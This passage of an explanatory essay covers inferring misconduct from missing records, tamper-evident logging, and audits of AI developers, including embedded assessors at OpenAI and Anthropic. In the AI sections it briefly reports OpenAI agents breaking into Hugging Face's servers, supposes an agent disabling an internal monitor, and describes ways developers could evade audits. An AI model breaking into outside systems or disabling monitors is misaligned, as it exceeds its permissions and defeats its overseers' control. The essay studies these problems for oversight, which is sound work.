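Investigators then had to find out when somebody removed the bolts. Boeing's records showed that workers at its factory in Renton, Washington, had repaired damaged rivets next to the plug in September 2023. They had to open the plug to reach the rivets. Boeing's procedures required a record of the opening, but the company could not find one. A photograph that Boeing employees exchanged on 19 September showed the plug closed again, with no bolts in the three visible positions. Insulation covered the fourth.

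The NTSB could therefore establish that workers had opened the plug at the factory and closed it without the bolts, although no record of the removal existed, but not which workers had done it. Security camera footage might have helped, but Boeing kept it for only 30 days, and interviews with the workers did not identify who was responsible. The NTSB did not need to name anyone to blame Boeing, in its 2025 final report, for not providing the training, guidance and oversight that workers needed to follow its procedure for removing parts.

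The missing record was useful evidence because Boeing's own rules required one. Together with the repair record and the photograph, its absence showed that workers had not followed the procedure, but not why. Boeing's working explanation was that nobody had ever created the record, and the gap would look the same whether a worker forgot or was deliberately saving time.

### When does silence mean bad news?

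Wirecard produced no bank statements for €1 billion, and Boeing produced no removal record. The economists Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), argued that under certain conditions an audience should infer the worst when someone fails to produce evidence.

Suppose five firms have safety scores of 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10, and each can prove its score at no cost. If all five kept quiet, outsiders would assume the average, 50. The firms with 90 and 70 would do better by revealing their scores. Once they have, the average of the other three is 30, so the firm with 50 reveals its score too. The average of the last two is 20, so the firm with 30 reveals its score as well. Only the firm with 10 stays silent, and everyone can work out its score.

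This argument depends on everybody knowing that the firm has a record to show. Ronald Dye dropped that assumption in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). If some firms have no record, outsiders can't tell whether a silent firm has bad news or nothing to reveal, so a firm with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for one that never had a record.

Let *b* be the chance that a firm behaved badly and *q* the chance that a record exists. Assume that a well-behaved firm shows its record if it has one, and that a badly behaved firm always stays silent. Silence then comes from all the badly behaved firms and from the well-behaved ones without a record:

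chance of silence = *b* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *q*) = 1 − *q*(1 − *b*)

chance of bad conduct after silence = *b* ÷ (1 − *q*(1 − *b*))

The next table applies this to 1,000 firms, 200 of which behaved badly (*b* = 0.2).

| Chance that a record exists (*q*) | Well-behaved firms with no record | All silent firms | Chance that a silent firm behaved badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 400 | 600 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 80 | 280 | 71% |
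| 0.99 | 8 | 208 | 96% |

If only half of firms keep records, missing records raise the estimated chance of bad conduct from 20% to 33%, or to 96% if nearly all firms keep them. A legal duty to keep records can therefore make their absence informative even if no official reads them, as long as well-behaved firms obey it. This is one argument for imposing such duties on AI developers.

In this calculation, *q* matters only for the well-behaved firms, since the others stay silent whether or not they have a record. An auditor therefore needs to ask how often a firm that had done nothing wrong would lack this record. A firm with €1 billion in the bank could almost always get a bank statement, though Wirecard could blame an uncooperative trustee. The Defense Department might well be unable to trace a spare part even if everyone had been honest, so its missing records are much weaker evidence of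 wrongdoing.

Well-behaved firms may also withhold records to protect trade secrets or on a lawyer's advice. If one in ten well-behaved firms with a record does so, the chance that a silent firm behaved badly falls from 96% to 70% in the last row of the table. The auditor can reduce this problem by offering to read the record under a confidentiality agreement, which makes trade secrets a weaker reason to refuse.

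A badly behaved firm can also forge its records. Suppose half of the 200 badly behaved firms do this convincingly when *q* is 0.99. A firm that shows no record still has a 93% chance of having behaved badly. But 100 of the 892 firms that show a record have forged it, so a firm that shows a record still has an 11% chance of having behaved badly. A duty to keep records is much less useful if nobody can check that they are genuine.

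Even a very suspicious gap in the records does not by itself give a financial auditor grounds for an adverse opinion, which under ISA 705 requires sufficient evidence of a misstatement. The auditor may have to disclaim an opinion despite thinking that fraud is likely. The auditor would help readers by also saying how unusual the gap was, for example that the firm had kept a report for each of the last 30 alarm tests except the one in dispute.

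### Lost electronic evidence in US courts

US federal courts are more reluctant to draw conclusions from a missing record than the calculation above suggests. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, in its present form since December 2015, covers electronic information that a party should have preserved for a lawsuit. It applies only if the party lost the information by not taking reasonable steps to keep it, and nobody can restore or replace it.

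If the loss of information harms the other side, the judge may order measures no greater than necessary to cure the harm, such as letting that side present evidence about the loss. The judge may impose the harshest measures only after finding that the party that lost the information intended to deprive the other side of it. These measures are presuming that the information was unfavourable, telling the jury that it may or must presume so, and deciding the case against that party.

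Before 2015, some federal courts allowed juries to draw this inference when a party had lost information merely through negligence. The committee that drafted the current rule rejected this approach because the information might have helped the party that lost it.

The committee was right about carelessness, but a court often can't tell whether a loss was careless. Suppose firms lose a crucial month of emails by accident 10% of the time, guilty or not, and another 30% of guilty firms delete them on purpose. The loss is then four times as likely at a guilty firm as at an innocent one. If the chance of guilt was 20% beforehand, it is now 50%, even though nobody has proved intent. A judge who can't find intent isn't allowed to tell the jury to presume the emails were damaging, but an auditor can treat the loss as a good reason to keep investigating.

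A court also has reasons to demand more proof than an auditor does. A court's presumption about missing records can decide the whole case, whereas an auditor who becomes more suspicious can look for other evidence. And if judges punished every accidental loss of records, firms might store everything forever at great expense.

The rule would also help little with a gap like Boeing's, because it covers lost information, which does not include a record that nobody created. The security footage existed, but its 30-day retention period ended in October 2023, before the accident gave Boeing any reason to expect a lawsuit. Even a separate legal duty to keep a record does not necessarily create a duty to preserve it for a particular lawsuit.

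On the first day of the engagement, an auditor can send the firm a written list of records to preserve, which makes later losses easier to interpret. If a log on that list disappears a month later, the firm can no longer explain the loss as routine deletion.

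## Making records hard to alter before the audit

A list of records to preserve, sent on the first day of an audit, protects only what still exists that day. If a manager changed a log last year, auditors can catch the change only if the firm had already set up its records so that later edits leave a mark. Such records are tamper-evident, meaning that other people can notice a later change even if nothing prevents it.

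### Separate recorders, locked storage and outside copies

The simplest measure is to have one person do the work and another record it. At the cold-storage company, a technician could check the rooms while a clerk in another department reads the sensors and keeps the log. The technician would then need the clerk's help to invent a reading or hide a failure. This makes it harder to falsify or omit entries, as well as to change them later, but a manager in charge of both people can order them to do so. Having the sensors write directly to the log removes the clerk whom a manager could pressure, though somebody can still unplug a sensor or move it to a colder room.

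Write-once storage systems won't overwrite or erase a record before a set date. Early systems burned the data into optical discs. Many newer ones use ordinary disks with software that blocks deletion, so an administrator with full access, or anyone who can get at the disks, may still be able to alter or delete records. The protection also starts only when a record reaches the store, so if a firm moves its log there at midnight, a manager can change the log until then.

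The firm could also send its log to an outsider, such as its insurer, every night. Like the supermarket's emailed copy of the August log, the insurer's copy would still show the original readings if a manager later edited the firm's copy. But the insurer would have to store a lot of data it may never read, and the firm would have to show the insurer the whole log.

### Trusted timestamps

Instead of handing over the document, a firm can lodge its hash, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from the file. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing even one digit gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. An outsider who holds the hash can later check whether the file has changed since the hash was lodged, but can't reconstruct the file from it.

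In the simplest timestamping, a service receives the hash, adds the time and signs both. Users have to trust the service, since it could sign a false time, and a thief who stole its signing key could produce backdated stamps. Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, proposed ways to make backdating infeasible even if the service colludes with the customer. In one of them, the service links each certificate to the one before it. To insert a document with last year's date, the service would have to change every later certificate, many of which other customers already hold.

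The company Surety has used these ideas since 1995 and has printed its current hash in the *New York Times*, according to Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (2020). To rewrite the older part of Surety's chain, a forger would also have to change the copies of the newspaper in homes and libraries.

Anyone with a document and its certificate can check that the document existed in exactly its present form at the stated time, as Haber and Stornetta explain in *Cryptographically Secure Digital Time-Stamping to Support Trust Management*. This works only while the hash function remains secure and certain hash values remain available. An auditor could therefore use a certificate dated in March to show that the report of the 3 March alarm test was not written in November.

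However, a firm can timestamp several versions of a record. Suppose the operations manager writes one report in which all 24 sensors worked and another in which five failed, and gets a stamp for each on 3 March. A year later the manager can show the auditor whichever report is more convenient. Both stamps are genuine, and the timestamping service could not detect the contradiction because it received only hashes.

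### A chain of three entries

A hash chain puts the records into a single sequence. Each entry contains some text and the hash of the previous entry, and its own hash is computed from both. In this example from the temperature log, the hashes are invented and shortened to two characters. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces hashes of 64 characters.

| Entry | Text | Previous entry's hash | This entry's hash |
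|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 August, −20 °C | none | a4 |
| 2 | 2 August, −9 °C | a4 | 7c |
| 3 | 3 August, −19 °C | 7c | e1 |

In October, a manager changes the second reading to −19 °C, which changes that entry's hash from 7c to 3b. The third entry still contains 7c, so anyone who recalculates the chain will find a mismatch. The manager then replaces 7c with 3b in the third entry, which changes that entry's hash from e1 to 58. Every hash now matches, so nothing in the chain reveals the edit. An ordinary laptop would take only seconds to rewrite a million entries this way.

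The manager gets caught if an outsider already holds e1. The auditor recalculates the chain, gets 58, and knows that something has changed, though not what the original entry said. If the company lodged a new hash every night, the auditor can also find where the changes begin. Here the value for 1 August still matches but the value for 2 August doesn't, so the first change is in the second entry. The auditor can also use lodged hashes to detect that somebody has cut entries off the end, which leaves a shorter but valid chain.

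A clerk who finds an honest mistake in a log like this, such as a typing error, adds a correction as a new entry and leaves the old one unchanged.

An outsider who has the hash of a short entry may also be able to guess the entry. There are only 401 possible readings between −30.0 °C and 10.0 °C, so the outsider could hash each one until a result matched. The company can prevent this by adding a long random number to each entry before hashing it and keeping the number for the auditor.

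### Merkle trees and witnesses

To check one old entry against the latest hash in a chain, an auditor needs the entry and everything after it. A Merkle tree greatly reduces the data needed. A computer builds the tree by hashing every entry, then hashing those hashes in pairs, and repeating the pairing until only one hash, called the root, is left.

If the log has eight entries, the firm can prove that the third is in it by supplying that entry and three hashes: one for entry 4, one for entries 1 and 2, and one for entries 5 to 8. The auditor hashes the entry, combines the result with the three hashes, and checks that this produces the root. For a log of a million entries, the proof needs only 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. The firm can show with a similarly short proof that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries, unchanged and in the same order.

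*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) presents a tree of this kind for a log whose operator nobody trusts. Auditors repeatedly challenge the operator to prove that particular events are still in the log and that the log is consistent with what they saw before. Crosby and Wallach considered earlier cryptographic methods too slow. Their tree handled more than 1,750 new events or 8,000 audits a second. The design protects events logged before the operator turned dishonest, and it assumes that whoever submits the events is honest. The second assumption poorly suits an audit of past conduct, because the people who submitted the events may be the ones under suspicion.

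A firm could also keep two complete logs and show one to the auditor and the other to its insurer. Each log would pass every test until the auditor and insurer compared roots. Witnesses, which are outside parties that sign the log's roots, make this comparison routine. Each witness keeps the last root it signed and signs a new one only after checking a proof that the new log extends the old one.

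If there are five witnesses and auditors accept a root only when four have signed it, two conflicting logs would need eight signatures, so at least three witnesses would have to sign both. If auditors required only three signatures, one dishonest witness would be enough. This assumes the witnesses are independent, so five computers belonging to the firm's cloud provider count as one. Witnesses check only that the log has grown without changes to earlier entries, so they will sign it even if the temperatures in it are invented.

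### Certificate Transparency

The best-known use of public logs is Certificate Transparency, which covers the digital certificates that let a web browser confirm it has reached, for example, a bank's real site. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates. In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and issued false certificates for Google and other sites. Google engineers then designed Certificate Transparency so that authorities submit certificates to public Merkle logs, and site owners can monitor the logs for certificates they never requested.

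Certificate logs had an early success in September 2015, when Google used them to find an unauthorised certificate for google.com issued by a subsidiary of Symantec, a security company. Symantec's first review listed 23 improper test certificates. Google, an outsider with access to the logs, found more in a few minutes, and Symantec then admitted to another 164 for real sites.

Certificate Transparency can also address omissions, because since 2018 Chrome has rejected new public certificates that lack evidence of logging. An authority that doesn't log a certificate leaves its customer with one that Chrome won't accept. The evidence is usually a log's signed promise to add the certificate within a day, so someone still has to check that the log added it. An incident register has no such protection, because a compressor failure thaws the food whether or not anyone records it.

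A firm can make missing results easier to detect for events it plans, such as tests, by registering each one before it starts. If the firm abandons a test after a bad result, the register still shows an entry with no outcome. Leading medical journal editors adopted a similar rule in 2005, when they began to refuse clinical trials that researchers had not registered before enrolling patients. A firm can still run a test without registering it, but others can refuse to accept the result.

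| Measure | False from the start | Omitted event | Changed or deleted later | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate recorder | Harder | Harder | Harder | The two people don't collude or obey the same manager |
| Write-once storage | No help | No help | Prevents most changes | Administrators can't get round the lock |
| Outsider's copy | No help | No help | Reveals the change and the original text | The outsider keeps the copy and gives it straight to the auditor |
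| Timestamp | Exposes back-dated documents only | No help | Reveals a change to the stamped file | The firm stamped only one version |
| Hash chain | No help | No help | Reveals a change | An outsider holds a recent hash |
| Public log with witnesses | No help | Helps only if an unlogged event has no effect | Reveals a change or a second version | Enough witnesses are honest and independent |

### Storage rules for American brokers

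Some firms have a legal duty to protect their records. Rule 17a-4 requires US securities brokers to keep many kinds of records for set periods, and in 1997 the SEC began to allow electronic storage if it was write-once. According to *SEA Rule 17a-4 and Related Interpretations*, from FINRA, the body that supervises brokers, the alternative that the SEC added in October 2022 is a system that keeps a time-stamped trail of every change and deletion, including who made it where applicable, and lets the firm re-create the original.

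Brokers had complained that they kept write-once copies only to satisfy the rule and ran their business on other systems. According to the SEC's release in the Federal Register (2022), even its own staff normally asked for records from the business systems, which were easier to search. The staff asked for the write-once copy when they suspected that someone had altered a record, which is the case that matters most in an audit of past conduct.

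The SEC intended the new option to be just as protective. It rejected a looser standard of "appropriate systems and controls" because it wanted an outcome that examiners could test, and examiners can now ask a broker to produce the original of a changed record. But a broker that keeps everything in one system no longer has a second copy that could reveal a change made by an administrator who bypassed the audit trail.

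Brokers previously had to engage a third party who had access to their electronic records and promised to supply them to regulators. The SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023) let a senior executive sign the promise instead, which is cheaper but less independent.

Under either option, the system must automatically verify the "completeness and accuracy" of its storage processes. The Federal Register explains that this requirement is meant to ensure that the system captures each record in full when somebody adds it. The check would not detect a trade that nobody entered. The audit trail also doesn't have to cover drafts that the rules don't otherwise require a broker to keep.

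The SEC's 2026 agenda includes possible further changes to brokers' recordkeeping rules, according to Law360's *SEC's 2026 Agenda Eyes Exec Comp, Recordkeeping Reforms*. On 1 September 2026 the SEC also proposed letting transfer agents, which keep the lists of who owns a company's securities, use a blockchain as the official list. A blockchain is a hash chain that is hard to rewrite because several computers normally hold copies. Mondaq's *Recordkeeping In The Blockchain Era* reports that the proposal does not expressly distinguish public networks from private ones, and requires the agent to keep exclusive control of the list. A chain kept only on the agent's own computers would be no safer than the three-entry example without a lodged hash.

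### The offence of destroying records

In October 2001, after the SEC had begun asking about Enron, staff at the company's auditor, Arthur Andersen, shredded large quantities of the auditor's Enron papers and deleted emails. They stopped in November, after the SEC sent a subpoena. Records held by an outsider are therefore not necessarily safe if the outsider also has something to hide.

A jury convicted Andersen of obstruction in June 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the verdict in 2005 because the judge's instructions had allowed jurors to convict without finding that Andersen knew it was doing wrong. The prosecutors had charged Andersen under a law against persuading other people to destroy documents, which fit shredding poorly.

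Congress filled the gap in July 2002 with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act. The Act made it a crime, punishable by up to 20 years in prison, to knowingly destroy, alter, conceal or falsify a record to obstruct a federal investigation, including one that has not yet begun. It also required auditors of listed companies to keep their working papers for at least five years.

The offence covers shredding and also false entries, which a hash chain can't address. But it doesn't create a general duty to make records, and prosecutors must prove intent. A manager who expects a record to lead to a long prison sentence may also decide that destroying it is worth the risk. The law is likely to deter more people when a lodged hash would expose the alteration.

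### Checking what an AI model learned from

AI developers keep records of the data they use to train a model, and an auditor may want to know whether those records are true. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose a check that uses the model itself. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and developers routinely save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. Under the proposal, the developer gives the auditor the training data in the order it was used, the training code and settings, and the checkpoints.

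The auditor could repeat the whole training run, but a government that did this for every model would have to spend as much on computing as all the developers combined. Repeating a few segments costs less. The auditor starts from one checkpoint, trains on the data the developer claims to have used next, and checks whether the result is close to the following checkpoint. The two won't be identical, because tiny variations in the hardware make every run slightly different.

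Repeating segments is a form of sampling and can easily miss a few fakes. If 10 of 1,000 segments are false and the auditor repeats 20 at random, the chance of including a false one is only about 18%. Choi and her co-authors therefore added a test cheap enough for every segment. A language model temporarily predicts text it has just trained on better than comparable text it has never seen. For each passage, the auditor calculates:

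memorisation = average error on unseen text − error on this passage

This figure should jump at the checkpoint right after the model trained on the passage. The researchers found the effect in GPT-2 and in Pythia models with up to a billion weights. If a developer simply made up a checkpoint, the jump should be missing.

The test can also put an upper limit on how much of the claimed data the developer skipped. Suppose the auditor ranks unseen passages by how much their memorisation scores rose and sets a cutoff just above the lowest tenth. If the developer skipped the whole segment, about 10% of its passages should fall below the cutoff. If only 2% do, the developer skipped at most about a fifth of the segment's passages (2 ÷ 10).

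A developer might instead work backwards from the finished model, choosing starting weights close to it or constructing data that steer training towards it. The researchers propose making the developer commit in advance to the random number that determines the starting weights and the order of the data. An auditor can't add this commitment afterwards, so the full method won't work on an old run whose developer didn't make it.

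The checks can use as little as 1.3% of the original computing, or $1.3 million worth for a run that used $100 million worth. But Choi and colleagues don't claim that the method is provably secure, and they expect it to miss a false account that differs from the true data by only a few items. A developer could probably hide a small file of instructions for making a weapon. The checks also require the developer to trust the auditor with access to the data and the weights.

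Unlike a hash chain, this method tests whether the record was true when the developer made it, because the checkpoints contain traces of the data. It cannot detect a training run that the developer never mentioned.

### Tests inside sealed hardware

*Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes a way to verify the results of safety tests without exposing the developer's model or other sensitive data. The test runs in a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that is closed off from the rest of the computer. The processor then signs a statement, called an attestation, identifying the program it ran. If that program reports hashes of the model and the test questions with the score, a developer can't invent a result or improve it later without invalidating the signature.

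*Attestable Audits* acknowledges that the proposal still depends on trusted hardware providers. Relying on their protections is a strong assumption when the audited firm keeps the machine in its own building. In 2024 security researchers defeated the protection on some AMD processors by tampering with a memory module, using about $10 of equipment, and AMD issued a fix. In October 2025 another team built a device for under $1,000 that read data passing to and from memory, and used it to extract keys that let them forge attestations. Chip makers generally don't promise protection against people with physical access, so the auditor would want the test to run in a data centre that the firm doesn't control.

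In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues judge that it is not yet technically or organisationally feasible for an audit to rule out material deception by a developer. Better hardware alone would not change that, because a developer could run an attested test ten times, each with a genuine signature, and show the auditor only the best score, as some drug laboratories did when testing batches. The sealed program could make this harder by recording each test in a public log before starting it, and not running the test if the log doesn't respond.

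## What auditors of AI developers can see and verify

Sealed hardware can't help verify a test that an AI developer ran without it, so an auditor examining the developer's past has to work mostly from ordinary company files. The developer's staff and software made nearly all of these files, and the developer usually controls the computers that store them.

### Safety records and their outside counterparts

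While a model trains, software keeps a training log of the data, settings and errors, and from time to time saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint. Researchers test some of these checkpoints and store the results. If the model can act as an agent, they may also keep transcripts of what it wrote, the actions it took and the results it received. When employees start using the model, monitoring software flags suspicious behaviour. Staff write up the serious cases in an incident register, and managers record their decision to release the model.

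An auditor can check a firm's bank balance against the bank's own records. Most of an AI developer's safety records can be only partly checked this way, because few outsiders need to record what happens inside the developer's computers.

| Record | Closest outside counterpart | What the counterpart leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | An outside tester's own results | Tests that only the developer ran |
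| Training log | A cloud company's record of computer use | What the computers were training, and on what data |
| Saved model versions | Public downloads, if the developer published the weights | Every unpublished version |
| Incident register | The records of an outside victim | Incidents that harmed nobody outside |
| Monitoring log | Logs of outside computers that an agent contacted | What the agent did on internal systems |
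| Release decision | The release date and any published safety report | Objections, warnings and the real reasons |

Among an AI developer's records, test results have the best outside record to check them against. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, publishes a dated list of its assessments. For example, its *Scheming research* includes its July 2026 findings on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI later misreported those findings, anyone could compare its account with Apollo's.

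Most outside testers only send questions to a model on the developer's servers, so they may not know which version of the model produced the answers. In a survey published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that assesses AI companies' safety practices, OpenAI said it had given outside assessors early checkpoints of its o3 model and the final launch candidates. A launch candidate may still differ from the version the public gets.

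Incidents that stay inside a developer are much harder for auditors to check. After OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face could look in its own logs. If an agent had instead tried to disable a monitor inside OpenAI, auditors would have had no outside victim to ask.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., January 2026) divides audits of AI developers into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At higher levels, auditors get more time and access and rely less on the company's honesty.

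| Level | Length | Access | Can detect | Cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months | Several model versions, a few internal documents, written representations | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, glaring gaps in documents | Any deliberate concealment, differences between documents and practice |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months at least | Some model internals, samples of logs, decision records, staff interviews | Negligence, cherry-picked test results, broken policies in the areas examined | Sophisticated fraud, undisclosed training runs |
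| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | Full access to models and relevant staff, internal safety messages, continuous monitoring | Most concealment, major undisclosed training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs throughout, several audit teams, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new ways to evade checks |

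The researchers warn that audits at the two lowest levels, AAL-1 and AAL-2, may detect errors but are less likely to detect intentional deception. An AAL-1 auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value. An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on direct evidence, but still assumes that the sampled records are typical and that the company isn't deceiving anyone. An AAL-2 audit could probably find failed tests that a company had carelessly left in its log, but might miss them if the company had deleted them.

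In January 2026 the researchers considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by mid-year. They judged AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible, but thought that with heavy investment AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year. They very roughly estimated that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more.

An audit can also be correct about one model and misleading about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. For example, auditors might find that a company controls its public chatbot well but never examine an internal model that has permission to change the company's code.

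Some of the tools have improved since January. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes trials of confidential testing, including one in which, according to Google DeepMind researchers, "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". A developer that can't see the prompts can't train its model to answer them, but this doesn't help verify an old test.

Outside testers still often get little time. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what AI models know about biology, agreed to assess OpenAI's Astra model in five business days before its release but got four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, advises that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Even an AAL-1 audit typically takes a few weeks.

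Giving auditors more time just before release would not solve the problem either. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants evaluators inside the company with the same access as employees. They could then watch some records being made instead of judging them a year later.

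### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million per violation for large developers.

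A company counts as large only if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, so the maximum fine for one violation is less than 0.2% of revenue. To impose the fine, the state would also have to show that the statement was false, which may depend on the company's own records. A developer that redacts a published document must keep the unredacted information for five years, but this rule doesn't require it to keep every test log, so an auditor can't treat every missing log as a breach of the law.

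The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers of the most capable models must document their testing and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can fine a developer that gives it incorrect or misleading information in reply to a formal request, or that refuses it access to a model it wants to evaluate. The EU recommends outside evaluators but does not require them, according to NPR.

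New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, broadly follows California's law but gives large developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. The state's attorney general will be able to sue them for false statements or failing to file reports. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

NPR reported in autumn 2026 that no law mandated outside evaluations. Illinois will require annual independent audits, but only from 2028. The value of that requirement will depend on how deep the audits go as well as how often they happen, because an audit like AAL-1 could satisfy a legal duty while taking most of the company's claims on trust.

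Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026. They promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to have an independent auditor or evaluator assess their safety practices. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the companies still largely control what outsiders can see, which risks they investigate and what they publish. An auditor can check the companies against these promises, but can't rely on the accord to get access.

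### OpenAI's embedded assessors

In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company announced agreements with four organisations.

| Assessor | What it will examine | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI chooses which staff are free to talk |
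| METR, a non-profit that tests AI models | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (training by reward) | The first assessment covers one training run |
| Transluce, a non-profit research lab | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | It can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models | Problems that appear in models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

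The firms assessing OpenAI will get some records that outsiders rarely see. OpenAI's list, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, includes checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and talks with the researchers responsible. Not every assessor gets everything on the list. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work inside OpenAI for four months.

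Transluce's pilot assessment of OpenAI will last six weeks, starting in early December. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff can read many transcripts from past training and test runs, along with safety-case documents, which set out the argument that a model is safe enough to use. They can also read some models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. These records are useful evidence of OpenAI's past conduct, but OpenAI selects the tests that Transluce will review and could leave out the weakest ones.

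Transluce's team needs OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI can screen its members for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce takes no payment. It will publish what access it asked for and which requests OpenAI refused, so readers can judge how much the refusals matter. OpenAI can ask for redactions, but its board's Safety and Security Committee will receive the full report.

The restrictions on staff contacts are more troublesome. If Apollo's assessors are approached by an employee OpenAI hasn't pre-approved, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Whistleblowers are most useful when managers don't know they are talking, and this rule makes that secrecy almost impossible in the pilot.

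Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this rule in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The rule makes an employee's account something like a written representation, because the company has to endorse it before Apollo can publish it. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal, so readers would at least know that something was missing.

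None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale. She also said that interviews with employees help outsiders find their blind spots. Slack matters for an audit of the past because staff may argue about a release there without recording their objections in the formal decision record. Messages written at the time are also better evidence than what the same people remember months later.

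Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say on so much of it. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, which is a reason to check its claims. However, Transluce states that its access is not comparable to an employee's, and OpenAI acknowledges that METR's scope is narrower than METR had proposed. Mowshowitz adds that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

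OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. The company has a reasonable security argument for limiting access, since each outsider with a full copy of its code could leak it. The argument is weaker for restricting private conversations with employees, who already know the company's secrets, or access to Slack on a computer that OpenAI supplies. The agreements are more useful than another four-day test, but they don't fulfil Altman's promise.

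### The October dismissals

OpenAI's employees may also be wary of talking to assessors because the company dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, in early October 2026. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong. He believed he was fired for warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' thinking. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*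 (2026) reports the three researchers' claim that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

OpenAI denied dismissing the three researchers for raising safety concerns. Its statement, reproduced in the Financial Express article *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, cited violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described. The company did not publish the details, so outsiders can't tell which account is right.

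Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI has since signed an agreement with METR, so it has not ended the relationship. But employees have seen colleagues who worked closely with outside evaluators lose their jobs, and may be more careful even if OpenAI's account is true. Hearing no complaints from staff in December should therefore reassure an assessor less than it would have in September.

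### Anthropic's arrangements

Anthropic has given one evaluator, METR, access much closer to what Altman promised. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the researchers as they would with colleagues who work on similar risks.

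METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic may ask for redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and details of a model's architecture. METR can say publicly what kind of information it removed and whether it thought the redaction was justified. OpenAI's right to request redactions from Transluce is broader, covering intellectual property and other non-public information.

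METR is so far the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers. Both METR and evaluators in the middle tier can publish without Anthropic's approval, but those in the middle tier get less information. Evaluators in the lowest tier, including SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Readers of an outside assessment of an Anthropic model therefore need to know the evaluator's tier.

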